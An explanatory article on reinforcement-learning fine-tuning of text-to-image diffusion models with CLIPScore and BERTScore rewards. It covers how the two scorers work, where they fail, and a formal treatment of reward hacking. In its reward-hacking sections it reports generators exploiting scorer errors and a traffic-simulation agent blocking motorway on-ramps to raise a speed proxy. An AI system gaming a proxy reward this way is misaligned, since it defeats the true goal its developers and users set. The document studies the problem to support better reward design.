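# Optimising text-to-image diffusion models against CLIPScore and BERTScore rewards

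## Text-to-image diffusion, automatic rewards and reward hacking

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its pictures look better or follow the prompt more closely. Fine-tuning can use reinforcement learning, in which the model being tuned (the generator) produces pictures, a program gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The reward often comes from other neural networks, which make mistakes, so a generator can reach higher and higher scores with pictures that people would call wrong or ugly. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

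In an early and much-cited experiment of this kind, Black, Janner and colleagues (*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. Their prompts each paired one of 45 common animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. Before fine-tuning, the model had a success rate of zero on one of these prompts, "a dolphin riding a bike".

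### From noise to a picture

During the original training, a program takes an image from the collection and mixes it with random noise, sometimes lightly and sometimes heavily. The network receives the noisy image, its caption and the noise level, and learns to estimate a slightly cleaner version. In use there is no image to begin from. The program draws an array of pure noise, $x_T$, and then repeats one operation $T$ times:

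$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\mu_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the cleaner array, $z$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it to add at step $t$. The last array, $x_0$, is the picture. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed code of the image, and a separate decoder turns the final code into pixels. Black and colleagues used 50 steps.

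Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, describe the early denoising steps as defining the layout, the middle ones as refining the style and the late ones as sharpening the objects. If the early steps leave no room for a bicycle, the late steps are unlikely to add one.

The prompt influences every step, and the strength of that influence is adjustable. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program adds $w$ times the first to $(1-w)$ times the second. Black and colleagues set $w$ to 5, so the result is five times the prediction with the prompt minus four times the prediction without it. This exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, but it cannot create a difference that the network never learned.

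### Why captioned images are not enough

The network might fail to learn that difference because of what its training minimises. The loss is the average of

$$\lVert \tilde{\mu}(x_0, t) - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

over images, captions and noise levels, where $\tilde{\mu}$ is the correct cleaner version, a weighted average of the clean image and the noisy one. Nothing in this expression compares a finished picture with a prompt. The loss is low when the network predicts the training images well on average, and a collection with few or no dolphins on bicycles puts almost no pressure on the network to get that scene right.

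Stable Diffusion's training captions make the problem worse. They come from LAION, which uses the alternative text that web pages attach to images. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* that this text may name the person in a photograph and the photographer but leave out the clothes, posture and background. They also found that the model often ignored prepositions and fell back on the most common relation between two things. Given "A pizza near a pineapple", it put the pineapple on the pizza. "Riding" could fail in the same way when the prompt is about a dolphin, since dolphins are usually in water.

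Segalis and colleagues measured how much of the problem came from the captions. They used a captioning model to rewrite the captions of 10 million images and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on the result. Human raters looked at four pictures for each of 200 everyday prompts from the MS-COCO dataset and selected those that followed the prompt. They selected 29.3% of the original model's pictures and 48.1% of the retrained model's. A control model with the same extra training on the old captions reached 33.4%, so most of the gain came from the new captions.

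Later developers adopted the remedy. According to *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024), machine-written captions became common practice after OpenAI's DALL-E 3, though captioning models sometimes describe things that are not in the image. Some developers also added a stage of tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected images. Stable Diffusion 3 is one example, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues that has since been updated. The zero for the dolphin prompt therefore applies to a 2022 model and should not be carried over to current ones. On GenEval, a standard test of simple prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, *EPIC* (2026) reports 90.0% for a system that checks and corrects its pictures as it goes, and describes the test as substantially saturated. Harder prompts have taken its place. *ODC* (2026)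 presents 300 of them, which three large language models proposed and people then selected so that mismatches would be easy to see.

### A number in place of a rater

The most direct remedy for reward hacking would be to have a person judge each picture and train on those judgements. This is feasible for an evaluation like that of Segalis and colleagues, with 800 pictures per model, but training needs far more. In the experiments of Black and colleagues, a run reached 50,000 pictures in about four hours. A single rater who spent ten seconds on each would need about 139 hours. The judgements also cannot be collected in advance, because the generator changes after every batch of 256 pictures. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses automatic scorers because it considers human feedback during training impractical.

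Both of the scores at issue here rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, in other words a vector, that a neural network computes from a text or an image. Training arranges the vectors so that things with similar meaning point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

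that is, multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Suppose that a network with only two coordinates maps the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike" to (3, 4), which has length 5. A correct picture maps to (4, 3), also of length 5, so its cosine with the prompt is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A picture of a dolphin leaping from the sea, with no bike, maps to (5, 0) and correctly scores lower, at 15/25 = 0.60. But if a picture of a dolphin lying beside a parked bike maps to (5, 12), which has length 13, its cosine is (15 + 48) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97, and the wrong picture scores slightly higher than the correct one. These numbers are invented, and real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, none of which simply stands for "bike". The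 arithmetic is the same, though, and the score depends only on where the network puts the picture.

CLIP is a pair of networks, trained together on images and texts, that maps both into one space so they can be compared directly. CLIPScore is essentially the cosine between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, rescaled as *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) describes. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the metric for the opposite task, grading a caption written for a given image, and its appeal was that it needed no human-written captions for comparison.

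The other approach is to have a vision-language model describe the image and a second program compare the description with the prompt. Black and colleagues asked the vision-language model LLaVA "what is happening in this image?" and used BERTScore, which compares two texts through the vectors of their words, as the reward. A caption is easier to inspect than a vector, but the comparison can't recover what the captioner leaves out or correct what it gets wrong.

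Both approaches are still in use. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, list CLIP among the rewards of DanceGRPO, a newer method for fine-tuning diffusion models. *TIT-Score* (2025) converts an image back into text to judge how well the image follows a long prompt.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

A user who enters the running prompt wants a good picture of a dolphin riding a bike. That is the true reward, or true goal. No program measures it, so CLIPScore and the BERTScore reward stand in for it as proxy rewards.

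*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of a hackable proxy. A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if, for some two behaviours, the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible randomised behaviour is allowed, a pair is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Practically every proxy, including CLIPScore, is therefore hackable by this definition, so knowing that a proxy is hackable tells a developer little about whether a particular training run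 will go wrong.

A definition closer to practice comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, which for image models means the original generator. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy:

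$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $R$ the true reward and $\pi$ the trained policy. One of their tests was a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the main road ran freely and everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380. The correlation had been real, but it held for ordinary driving, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. An image score has the same weakness if it works on the pictures that the original generator tends to make and training leads to pictures that the original would almost never have made.

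*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to image generators. In one example, the reward checks whether requested text is legible in the picture. A generator trained on this reward with Flow-GRPO, a recent reinforcement-learning method, scored well, but its pictures became noisy and their backgrounds blurred. This could happen even if the checker read every letter correctly, because the reward covered only the text.

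Reward hacking, which many papers call overoptimisation, is a rise in the proxy reward while performance on the true goal falls. This definition leaves open the baseline from which the fall is measured, which matters when comparing results. Skalse and colleagues depict a typical course in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then drops while the proxy keeps rising. If the share of correct pictures rose from 30% to 50% during training and then fell to 40%, no hacking would have occurred by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, because 40% is still better than the original model. Measured from the peak, however, the last stretch of training would have done harm. The dolphin prompt is an extreme case because the original success rate was zero, so training could not make it worse on prompt match alone. Hacking can show up there only if the true goal also includes picture quality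 or if results are averaged over many prompts.

Some papers use the term "reward hacking" more broadly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says that hacking occurs if the proxy ever greatly overestimates the true reward, so every badly overrated picture would be an instance. *PAST* (2026) includes a loss of variety among the symptoms and describes the problem in diffusion models as unresolved.

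### Metric error, exploitation and side effects

The loose usage groups together problems that require different evidence. A *metric error* is a wrong score for an ordinary picture, and it can occur without any training. The parked bike that scored 0.97 is one example. *EPIC* collects others from GenEval, whose scorer relies on an object detector. The disagreements with that scorer extend to colour, counting and position, and *EPIC* attributes them to an old scorer that no longer suits newer pictures. Such errors can make a generator look better or worse than it is.

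Hong and colleagues measured metric error directly on 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same prompt, and people had marked one as free of visible defects and the other as defective (for example, with a duplicated limb or a bent racket). HPS, a scorer trained to predict human preference, gave the defect-free picture the higher score in 108 pairs and the defective one in 94, barely better than chance. A scorer based on object detection gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Hong and colleagues did not test CLIPScore or the BERTScore reward, and they chose the pairs for their defects, so the results don't show how often a typical picture gets the wrong score.

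*Exploitation* occurs when training moves the generator towards the scorer's errors because they raise the reward. If pictures with a parked bike outscore pictures with a ridden one, and their share grows from 5% to 60% over a run, the generator has exploited the error. Showing this requires evidence that the faulty pictures became more common and, which is easier to overlook, that the fault itself raised the score. Hong and colleagues went on to train Janus-Pro, an image generator that works without diffusion, on several rewards. Each reward rose while scores of other kinds fell, and defective pictures appeared under every reward. They interpret this as the model exploiting a loophole. That interpretation is convincing for the narrowing towards each reward's own measure, but less so for the defects. A scorer that gives a defective picture and a sound one the same score neither rewards nor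 penalises defects, so they may have appeared for other reasons.

A *side effect* is a change that nobody asked for, whether or not it raised the reward. In Black and colleagues' animal experiment, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons or artwork as training went on. They suggested two possible explanations. Animals doing household chores probably appear more often as drawings than as photographs in the original training data, so a generator that gets better at such scenes might also pick up the drawing style. Or LLaVA may recognise the content of simple cartoons more easily, in which case the style itself raises the reward. Only the second explanation would involve a weakness in the scorer, and even then a drawing of a dolphin on a bike is a problem only for a user who wanted a photograph. It therefore helps to record style separately from prompt match. *Distill the Correction,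 Not the Rewrite* (2026) does this for the newer generators Qwen-Image-2512, SD3.5-M and FLUX.2-klein by having a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about each picture to detect visual styles that the prompt did not request.

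## CLIPScore: comparing an image with a prompt

CLIPScore takes both of its vectors from CLIP, so its strengths and errors come from how OpenAI trained those two networks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They searched for texts containing at least one of 500,000 terms, a list that began with every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

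### Training on matching pairs

CLIP's image encoder outputs one vector per picture. Its text encoder takes a sequence of up to 76 tokens (word fragments) and also outputs one vector. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, and CLIPScore compares the picture and the text only through the cosine of the two vectors.

In each training step, the program draws a batch of $N$ image–text pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text, which gives an $N \times N$ table with the correct pairs on the diagonal. It then turns each image's row of cosines into probabilities and penalises the networks when the correct text gets a low one. For image $i$ the penalty is

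$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s \cos(v_i, c_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s \cos(v_i, c_j)}}$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of the image, $c_j$ the vector of text $j$, and $s$ a scale factor that the program also adjusts during training. The same calculation down each column covers the opposite task of finding the right image for a text, and the loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every correct text competed with 32,767 others.

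This loss depends only on differences between cosines. If every cosine in a row rose by 0.1, the probabilities would stay the same, so training does not push the cosine of a perfect match towards 1. But small differences between cosines can have a large effect on the probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped $s$ at 100, and at that value a text whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

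Radford and colleagues chose to match whole texts with images because it was more efficient. They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted which words occurred, in any order. Replacing word prediction with matching made the baseline another four times more efficient. The resulting networks could do many tasks without further training, including reading some of the writing in images.

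### The formula and its scale

Hessel and colleagues in *CLIPScore* built their metric on one particular version of CLIP, called ViT-B/32. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and outputs vectors of 512 numbers. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, which slightly improved the results, and computed

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

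The cut-off at zero is a precaution, since none of the observed cosines were negative. They ranged from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to between 0 and 1 to make the scores easier to read. A cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1, so the score is not a percentage or a probability, although it looks like one. The metric takes little compute, and a single consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 pairs per minute.

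CLIPScore has no fixed value that stands for a correct picture, so its scores are easy to misread. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the animal prompts with the method of Black and colleagues, then tested it on prompts of the same form that were not used in training. The average cosine was 0.3515 for the original model and 0.3698 after fine-tuning. Multiplying these by 2.5 gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. A reader could take 0.88 as 88 out of 100 and conclude that the original model had hardly any room to improve, or take the raw cosines as a sign that both models are poor, but the results support neither conclusion.

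The multiplication is also improper here because Hu and colleagues used a larger encoder, ViT-H-14. Hessel and colleagues state that their factor applies only to ViT-B/32, since other versions of CLIP may produce a different range of cosines. For the same reason, a generator that averages 0.37 under ViT-H-14 is not necessarily better than one that averages 0.31 under ViT-B/32. Comparisons between different prompts are doubtful even with one encoder. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.3515 on the animal prompts, 0.3168 on prompts that pair a colour with a fruit or vegetable, and 0.2977 on prompts about the position of two objects. The model may be worst at positions, but some phrases may also score lower than others with any image.

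The factor of 2.5 makes little difference within a training run. Hu and colleagues normalise the rewards before using them, subtracting an average and dividing by the spread, which removes any constant multiplier. The generator's updates depend on which pictures score above the others, and by how much relative to the spread. Unlike the multiplier, the choice of encoder can change that ranking.

### Agreement with human raters

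The case for CLIPScore rests on its agreement with human ratings of captions. Hessel and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau on several existing collections of ratings, mostly for literal descriptions of everyday photographs. Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs where the metric's order matches the raters' order minus the share where it doesn't. Multiplied by 100, it runs from −100 to 100, and a value of 51 means agreement on roughly three pairs out of four.

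On Flickr8K-Expert, where expert raters graded 5,664 image–caption pairs from 1 to 4, CLIPScore reached 51.2 and the best older metric reached 50.1. On Flickr8K-CF, which has 145,000 yes-or-no judgements from crowd workers, CLIPScore scored 34.4 and the runner-up 29.5. On a third collection, Composite, the scores were 53.8 and 52.4. Two of the three leads are small, but CLIPScore used no reference captions, while the older metrics all needed several human-written captions for each image.

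CLIPScore separates correct captions from wrong ones well, but is a weak guide to which of two correct captions people prefer. Given two human-written captions, one correct and one wrong, it scored the correct one higher in 99.3% of cases. When the wrong caption differed from the true one only by a plausible change of noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. When both human captions were correct, CLIPScore matched the raters' preference 56.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

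Its worst results came from captions that do more than describe:

- For news photographs, it agreed with raters in 65% of comparisons, while METEOR, an older metric based on word overlap with a reference caption, agreed in 93%. News captions name people and occasions that often cannot be verified from the image.
- Raters found captions written in a personal tone more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time. CLIPScore favoured the plain description 80% of the time.
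- On clip-art, it beat random guessing by a wide margin but fell short of the metrics that had reference captions.

The first two results matter little for image generation, because prompts usually describe what the picture should contain. The clip-art result matters more, because the pictures in Black and colleagues' experiment turned into cartoons during training, and the strongest evidence for CLIPScore comes from photographs.

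### One prompt and many images

Hessel and colleagues suggested that future work try CLIPScore as a reward for training captioning models, which generate text for a given image. Training an image generator reverses the task, since the prompt is fixed and the image is optimised to raise the score. The formula is symmetric in image and text, but different errors matter in the two tasks.

Take two captions, "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree", with a photograph for each. Suppose CLIP gives these (invented) cosines:

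| | Photograph of the tree in the cart | Photograph of the cart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| "the tree is in the shopping cart" | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| "the shopping cart is in the tree" | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Each photograph has a higher cosine with its own caption than with the other, so comparing scores within a column gives the right answer both times. Comparing scores within a row gives one wrong answer. For the second caption, the photograph of the tree in the cart scores 0.30, while the correct photograph scores 0.28. The first photograph has an advantage with both captions, perhaps because its objects are larger or clearer, and this outweighs the small difference that their arrangement makes. The advantage cancels out when one image is compared with several captions, but not when several images are compared with one prompt. A generator trained on the second caption would therefore get a higher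 reward for putting the tree in the cart.

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested both directions. Four expert annotators wrote 400 pairs of captions, each pair containing the same words in a different order, and found a photograph for every caption. A model earns the text score for an example if it picks the right caption for both photographs, and the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions. The group score requires everything to be right at once. For CLIP with ViT-B/32, the encoder of the original metric, the percentages were:

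| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

The image score is the one that resembles generator training, and CLIP's was well below the chance level of one quarter. The score requires the right photograph for both captions, so a model that ranks the same photograph higher both times gets one choice right but scores zero. The low score suggests that CLIP often did this; it does not mean that CLIP systematically chose the wrong photograph. When both photographs came from one series, with the same people and a similar background, CLIP's image score was zero.

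None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, including CLIP, beat chance on the image score, and the best scored 20.5. Several of these models process the image and text together, so CLIP's use of separate encoders cannot fully explain its low score.

*Winoground* also measures more than sensitivity to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a later analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text, so a model may fail those examples for reasons other than word order. They explain only part of CLIP's low score, however. If CLIP had failed all of them and passed the rest, it would have scored far higher than 10.5%.

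### Word order, relations, counts and negation

The weakness is easier to understand if we imagine a text encoder that gives every word a vector and adds the vectors up. The sums for "a dolphin riding a bike" and "a bike riding a dolphin" would be identical, because addition ignores order. This kind of representation, called a bag of words, would show that a dolphin, a bike and riding are involved, but not who rides what. It would also lose the link between an object and its attributes, so "a black jacket and a blue sky" would have the same sum as "a blue jacket and a black sky".

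The real encoder processes words in order, but its output may lose some of that order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) measured this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, using more than 50,000 cases. For each image, a model had to choose between a correct phrase and one with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly in 62% of the cases about attributes, 61% of those about verbs and 56% of those about spatial relations, compared with 50% for guessing. The output therefore keeps some information about structure, but far too little to judge a single picture reliably. These tests also hold the image fixed and vary the text, which is the easier direction for CLIP on *Winoground*.

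The loss may occur because a single vector is too small to represent a whole scene, or because CLIP's training did little to reward storing the structure. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue for the second explanation, based on an experiment on retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a text in a large collection, or the right text for an image. When they shuffled the words of the captions, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them, most models lost only a little accuracy.

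The contrastive loss essentially trains the networks for retrieval. They must match a photograph of a horse eating grass to its caption among thousands of texts in the batch about kitchens, football matches and shoes, and "horse" plus "grass" is usually enough to find the right one. The batch almost never contains the caption "the grass is eating the horse", so the loss rarely penalises the networks for treating it as equivalent to the correct caption.

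Yuksekgonul and colleagues' fine-tuning results also support their explanation. They fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included very similar images, as well as captions with their words rearranged. Its performance on attributes and relations improved significantly, even though it still produced one vector per image and one per text. A single vector can evidently hold more structure than CLIP's original training put there, although this doesn't show that it can hold everything a complicated prompt requires.

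Counts and negation pose related problems. "Three dolphins" and "two dolphins" differ by one word, and a picture with the wrong number still matches the rest of the phrase. CLIPScore has no step that counts the objects in the image and checks the total against the prompt. Negation may be worse. In "a street with no cars", the word "cars" may move the text vector closer to those of pictures with cars, and web captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, so the networks have had few chances to learn that "no cars" means a street without them. This is a prediction based on how CLIPScore works, and none of the scores quoted here measures negation separately.

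The generator may share this weakness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues connect their results with earlier findings that image generators with a CLIP text encoder have difficulty with relations. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses a CLIP text encoder, so when it swaps the two objects in a prompt, a reward based on CLIP may be poorly suited to correcting the error.

All these results are from 2022, and CLIP-type encoders have since grown. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* computed CLIPScore with 19 of them and compared the scores with human ratings of captions. On Flickr8K-Expert, the original ViT-B/32 reached a tau of 51.5. Three English-language encoders of the larger ViT-H/14 size, which Hu and colleagues used for their reward, reached between 54.9 and 56.6. The best was a model from Apple with about nine times as many parameters as ViT-B/32 and about twelve times as much training data.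 On VICR, a newer and more carefully collected set of ratings, ViT-B/32 reached 67.1 and the Apple model reached 74.4.

A developer who uses CLIPScore today therefore has good reason to choose a newer encoder. But the gain is moderate for so much more data, and it is in overall caption quality. An encoder could achieve it by recognising more objects and finer details while remaining just as insensitive to relations such as who rides what. The *Winoground* percentages don't necessarily apply to these encoders, but the better ratings don't show that the problem has gone away.

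### A reward built from near-miss captions

If a picture's general advantage is part of the problem, subtracting it may help. Students on a reinforcement-learning course at Stanford University tried this in a project report, which was not peer-reviewed. They used a language model to write altered versions of each prompt, for example with two colours swapped or "right" changed to "left". The reward was the picture's CLIPScore with the true prompt minus its average CLIPScore with the altered ones, so anything that raises the score equally for all of the captions cancels out. In the shopping cart example, the reward for the second caption would be 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 with the wrong photograph and 0.28 − 0.27 = +0.01 with the right one, so the right photograph would now score higher.

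The subtraction helps only if CLIP already scores the true caption higher than altered ones. The students tested this on 100 existing images, comparing each correct caption with six altered versions. The true caption scored highest in 36% of cases, compared with about 14% expected from guessing. For spatial relations, it scored highest in only 17%. Counting was the best category, at 53%, so CLIP is somewhat sensitive to numbers. Averaged over all images, the strongest altered caption scored slightly higher than the true one, 0.3051 against 0.3038.

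The students then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the new reward and, for comparison, with plain CLIPScore. On a benchmark for composition, the attribute score rose from 0.387 for the untrained model to 0.389 with plain CLIPScore and 0.392 with the new reward. The spatial relation scores were 0.274, 0.288 and 0.281, in the same order, and both trained models did slightly worse than the untrained one on counting. The students attribute the lack of progress partly to CLIP's weakness and partly to their short training, a single pass over 5,600 prompts.

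The second reason alone makes the result inconclusive. Both rewards stayed almost flat throughout training, so the generator never learned to score well on either, and the experiment cannot show what a generator that did would produce. The test on existing images is more informative. It suggests that subtraction can remove a picture's general advantage but cannot add a distinction between left and right that the vectors barely contain.

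### What a high score supports

Suppose two pictures for "a dolphin riding a bike" score 0.36 and 0.30 under the same encoder. If both are ordinary pictures, the higher score is fair evidence that the first contains more of what the prompt names, such as a bicycle that is missing from the second. It is weak evidence that the dolphin is riding the bicycle rather than lying next to it, and it does not guarantee that there is only one dolphin or that the picture is free of defects. We can conclude even less from a score of 0.36 for a single picture, because no threshold separates correct pictures from incorrect ones across prompts and encoders.

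The score also does not show where a mismatch lies or how reliable the number is. To address both gaps, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, recompute CLIPScore many times with random words of the caption and random patches of the image hidden. The spread of the results measures uncertainty, and a word whose removal raises the score is probably wrong. This works when an object is missing from the picture. It seems less promising when a relation is swapped, because every word still matches something in the image and the error lies in the arrangement. Metrics that use a vision-language model to answer separate questions about the picture can test the arrangement directly.

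All of this assumes ordinary pictures. After training on CLIPScore, a high value may also come from the model exploiting the score. Hu and colleagues used CLIPScore as both the reward and a measure of success, so their rise from 0.3515 to 0.3698 shows only that training raised its own reward and that the gain carried over to new prompts. To test whether the pictures also matched the prompts better, they asked 80 people to choose the best fit among three pictures, one from the original model, one from the method of Black and colleagues and one from their own variant of that method. Their variant had the highest CLIPScore and won the human comparison on all three types of prompt, so both measures gave the same winner, at least in that experiment.

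## The BERTScore reward: captioning the image, then comparing texts

CLIP reduces an image to one vector before comparing it with the prompt. Black and colleagues represented the image with a sentence instead. They gave LLaVA each generated image with the question "what is happening in this image?" and used the similarity between its answer and the prompt as the reward.

LLaVA may well write "bicycle" where the prompt has "bike", so counting shared words would be too crude. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed BERTScore to grade machine translations and image captions, which have the same problem. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", two older metrics based on word overlap scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "foreign" with "imported" because it compares their vectors.

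### Matching the words

BERTScore splits both texts into tokens and passes each text through a language model such as BERT, which outputs one vector per token. Each vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so the "bat" in "a bat playing chess" gets a different vector from the one in "a baseball bat". BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between every token vector in one text and every token vector in the other, and keeps the best match for each token.

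There are two ways to average these best matches. Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the token vectors of the reference text and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ those of the candidate text. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

$R$ is the recall and $P$ the precision, and they combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Black and colleagues used the prompt as the reference and LLaVA's description as the candidate. Their reward was recall alone, which measures how well the description covers the prompt (precision measures the reverse).

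Suppose that the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA writes "a bear riding a bike". Leaving out the articles, the cosines might be as follows (these numbers are invented, like all the others in this example):

| | bear | riding | bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dolphin** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| **riding** | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| **bike** | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The best matches for the three prompt words are 0.80, 0.96 and 0.97, so the recall is 0.91. The word "riding" does not match itself perfectly because its vector also reflects the different animal. Two other descriptions of other pictures might give these results:

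| Description | dolphin | riding | bike | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dolphin rides a bicycle" | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "a bear riding a bike" | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "a dolphin riding a bike on a beach with an umbrella and dogs" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The wrong animal lowers the score by only 0.04. "Bear" still gets most of the credit for "dolphin", since both are animals and both are riding a bike. If we also counted the two articles as perfect matches, the difference would shrink to 0.024.

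The long description has the highest recall, although the prompt doesn't mention a beach, an umbrella or dogs. Each prompt word needs only one good match, so the additional words don't affect the average. They lower the precision, because "beach", "umbrella" and "dogs" match the prompt poorly (say 0.62, 0.57 and 0.70). With F1 as the reward, the bear would score higher than the dolphin on the beach, 0.91 to 0.87.

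Partial credit helps when no picture is correct yet. Black and colleagues thought the dolphin prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone, because there would have been no reward signal. That is true of a strict right-or-wrong reward. Under BERTScore, failed pictures still differ in score, so there is a signal, but it may steer the model in the wrong direction. The caption "A dolphin leaping from the sea" might match the three prompt words at 0.95, 0.72 and 0.60, for a recall of 0.76. The bear on the bike scores far higher, so training would first favour bicycles with the wrong rider.

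### Weights and scales

Zhang and colleagues offer an option that reduces credit for uninformative words. It weights each token by its inverse document frequency, or idf:

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log(\text{share of reference texts that contain } w)$$

The 45 animals and three activities make 135 possible prompts. Almost all contain "a", so its idf weight is near zero. "Riding" and "bike" occur in a third of the prompts and get a weight of about 1.1, while "dolphin" occurs in one in 45 and gets about 3.8. With these weights, the recall in the example becomes 0.96 for "a dolphin rides a bicycle" and 0.86 for the bear, so the penalty for the wrong animal grows from 0.04 to 0.10. Black and colleagues do not mention using idf weights, although they seem ideal for prompts built from a template.

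The second option, baseline rescaling, makes the scores easier to read. Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from the web, a million pairs per language and model, and took the average score $b$ as the lower end of a new scale:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

For one system that translates German into English, they report a recall of 0.9417 before rescaling and 0.6542 after it, which implies a $b$ of about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences thus score around 0.83 with that model, which leaves a range of only about 0.17 between an unrelated description and a perfect one. Real scores therefore lie much closer together than the invented ones above. This is why Black and colleagues caution that a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in relevance, and why the improvement looks smaller in their reward curves than in their pictures.

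Rescaling BERTScore does not change the order of the scores, and normalising the rewards during training cancels the rescaling out, as it does the factor of 2.5 in CLIPScore.

### Missing objects and extra objects

Some evidence suggests that recall is the right component of BERTScore for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 12 systems that captioned MS-COCO photographs, correlating each system's average score with the share of its captions that people rated as good as or better than human ones. The correlation was 0.888 for recall, 0.917 for recall with idf weights, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. A good caption may mention things that the reference captions leave out, which would explain precision's poor result. In a separate test on shortened texts, the correlation with how well the meaning was preserved was 0.64 for recall and 0.36 for precision.

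The caption result covers only 12 systems and uses averages over a whole set of photographs, so errors on single captions partly cancel, whereas a reward has to rank individual pictures. The people in that study were also grading captions, while the reward is a grade for the picture, computed as if the caption were accurate.

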